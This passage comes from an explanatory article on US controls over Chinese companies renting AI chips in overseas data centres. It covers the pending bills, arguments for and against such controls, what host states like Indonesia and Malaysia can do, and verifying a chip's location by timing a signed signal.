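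This definition is broad enough to cover a student in Munich who rents one Nvidia chip in Virginia. But the bill would leave BIS to decide which items, countries and uses to restrict, so it would not by itself forbid anything. The bill's sponsors have made clear that they mainly want to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres for AI.

The definition is narrower than the November rule in one respect. The engineers who flew to Malaysia might not count as remote users while they were in the same building as the servers. The November rule would apply wherever the engineers sat, because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters.

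The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The Senate had not voted on its companion bill by the end of July, and lawmakers have since put similar provisions into other legislation.

On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, describes this as the first time he had signalled support for them. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres and would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. The Remote Access Security Act is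 not one of the three by name, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so controls on remote access could become law without a separate Senate vote on that act.

### Arguments over controlling rentals

The main argument for controlling rentals is that if 15,000 B200s would be dangerous in Tencent's hands in Shenzhen, it makes little sense to let Tencent train the same model on them in Japan. Physical possession of the chips matters for a weapon that has to compute on the spot, but not for training. Representative Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told Congress that the cloud gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the export rules. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar makes a similar argument in support of the November rule.

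Supporters also expect controls to improve the US bargaining position. China has less reason to offer concessions for a licence to buy chips if its companies can rent better ones abroad. Tan reports that the United States has already eased some export restrictions in exchange for access to Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

Opponents reply that customers will go to other suppliers. If renting out Nvidia chips brings US paperwork, a data centre company in Thailand might buy Chinese chips instead, and Thailand might adopt Chinese technical standards along with them. The threat is limited for now because Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to export. Huawei's chips also do much less computing per unit of electricity than Nvidia's, as Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia shows. The objection will strengthen if Chinese manufacturers catch up while data centres in Southeast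 Asia are still growing quickly.

Cloud companies would also do much of the work of checking customers. A provider has to find out who ultimately owns a customer, how much computing the customer gets in total and sometimes what the customer uses it for. The US Government Accountability Office has found that controls on physical hardware already stretch BIS, so the agency would struggle to do these checks itself. Tan suggests limiting the burden by applying strict checks to companies already under US restrictions and auditing other customers only above a certain amount of computing. The threshold in the November rule works partly this way.

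China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China responded by restricting exports of rare earths. Both sides then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which US arms manufacturers need. In July 2026, China called the proposed US chip measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

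Another objection is that rentals may help US intelligence agencies follow Chinese AI development, since US surveillance law lets them collect foreigners' data from US cloud providers. This is a weak reason to permit the rentals that prompted the controls. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in other countries because the United States can collect intelligence more easily at home. If so, the agencies learn the least from those rentals.

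Some of these objections, such as retaliation and the growth of Chinese suppliers, apply just as much to the ban on selling chips. A government that accepts those drawbacks for sales will struggle to justify exempting 15,000 rented chips. The burden on cloud companies is more specific to rentals, because their customers can change every month, while a chip seller has to check a buyer only once.

### What the host states can do

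Indonesia could have controlled INF Tech's rental more directly than the United States could. Without foreign help, Indonesia could have inspected the machines, demanded the customer's name or cut off the electricity. The table shows which powers each state has when a Chinese company rents US-designed chips from an Indonesian company in Indonesia.

| Action | United States | Indonesia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
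| Inspect the machines | Only with Indonesia's consent | Yes | Only with Indonesia's consent |
| Switch them off | No | Yes | No |
| Block the next delivery of US chips | Yes | Yes, at customs | No |
| Punish the customer at its headquarters | No, but it can restrict the customer's supplies | No | Yes |

Host states have had little reason to stop these rentals, which bring investment and break no local law. Their interests can still overlap with those of the United States when someone lies to customs. Singapore has investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers exported to Malaysia. In June 2025, US agents and Singapore police made on-site checks at Megaspeed together. The US agents needed Singapore's cooperation, which it could have refused.

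A country that hosts data centres can also set its own rules. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship high-performance AI chips of US origin. It could also require data centres to register large foreign customers, or forbid them to share customers' names with the US government. Such a ban would leave Malaysian operators with contradictory orders from two governments, as happened to OVHcloud in Canada.

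That kind of refusal could have consequences under the November rule. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It has also added a licence requirement for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal.

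Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from this last requirement if the supplier files certain reports. AWS can therefore get chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian rival can. That could put more of the region's computing under American operators, over which the United States can claim jurisdiction through their nationality as well as through the chips. A host country that wants a domestic cloud industry has good reason to resent the exemption, but it could do little about it without another supplier of chips.

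### Checking a chip's location by timing a signal

Controls on rentals depend on the chips being where their owners say they are. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people smuggle computers with Nvidia chips into China. One way to detect this is to send a chip a message and measure how long the reply takes.

A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends the signature back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the signature in advance, and because the key is secret, the server can tell which chip replied.

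Light in fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back. If the connection is fibre, a reply within t milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is within about 100t km of the server. For a limit that holds for any kind of link, the inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 150t km.

Suppose a US licence allows a chip to go to a data centre in Johor, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from the chip after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 400 km of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in China, which is what the US government mainly wants to know. The test does not prove that the chip is in Johor or even in Malaysia, because part of Sumatra is also within 400 km of Singapore.

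The data centre in this example is only 30 km from the server, and light could make the round trip in 0.3 milliseconds. The other 3.7 milliseconds come from bends in the cable, equipment along the route and the time the chip takes to sign the number. Because the server measures only the total time, each extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the radius. If a busy network delayed the reply to 25 milliseconds, the circle would extend to 2,500 km and include Hainan, so the test could no longer show that the chip in Johor was outside China.

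A slow reply is not evidence of smuggling. An inspector can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough to limit how far away the chip can be. Servers closer to the data centre also help, and testing from several servers narrows the chip's possible location to the area where their circles overlap.

The test must be more precise when the nearest forbidden territory is closer. From Singapore, any reply within 19 milliseconds rules out Hainan. From Hanoi, roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, a reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and delays in ordinary equipment could take up most of that time.

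Even a perfect timing test would locate a chip without identifying the customer using it. The chips INF Tech used would have passed because they were in Indonesia, where their owner said they were. Timing can help detect smuggling, but controls on rentals still depend on knowing who the customers are.

US law does not yet require location checks. The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills that Scott agreed to attach to the defence bill, would require the Commerce Department to ensure that advanced AI chips sent abroad are tracked, either by location or through inventories, Faisal reports. The act would not necessarily require timing measurements, since a company might satisfy an inventory rule by showing inspectors its racks.

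Nvidia has moved faster than Congress on tracking chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that this software can track processors for US government audits.

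A condition in a sales contract can take effect without a vote in Congress or a treaty with the host country. The host could still forbid companies on its territory to send such data to Nvidia. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely, and Nvidia denied that they could. Indonesia or Malaysia might also worry about a foreign company reporting on machines in their countries, but data centres there that refused to send the data would risk losing access to Nvidia's next chips.
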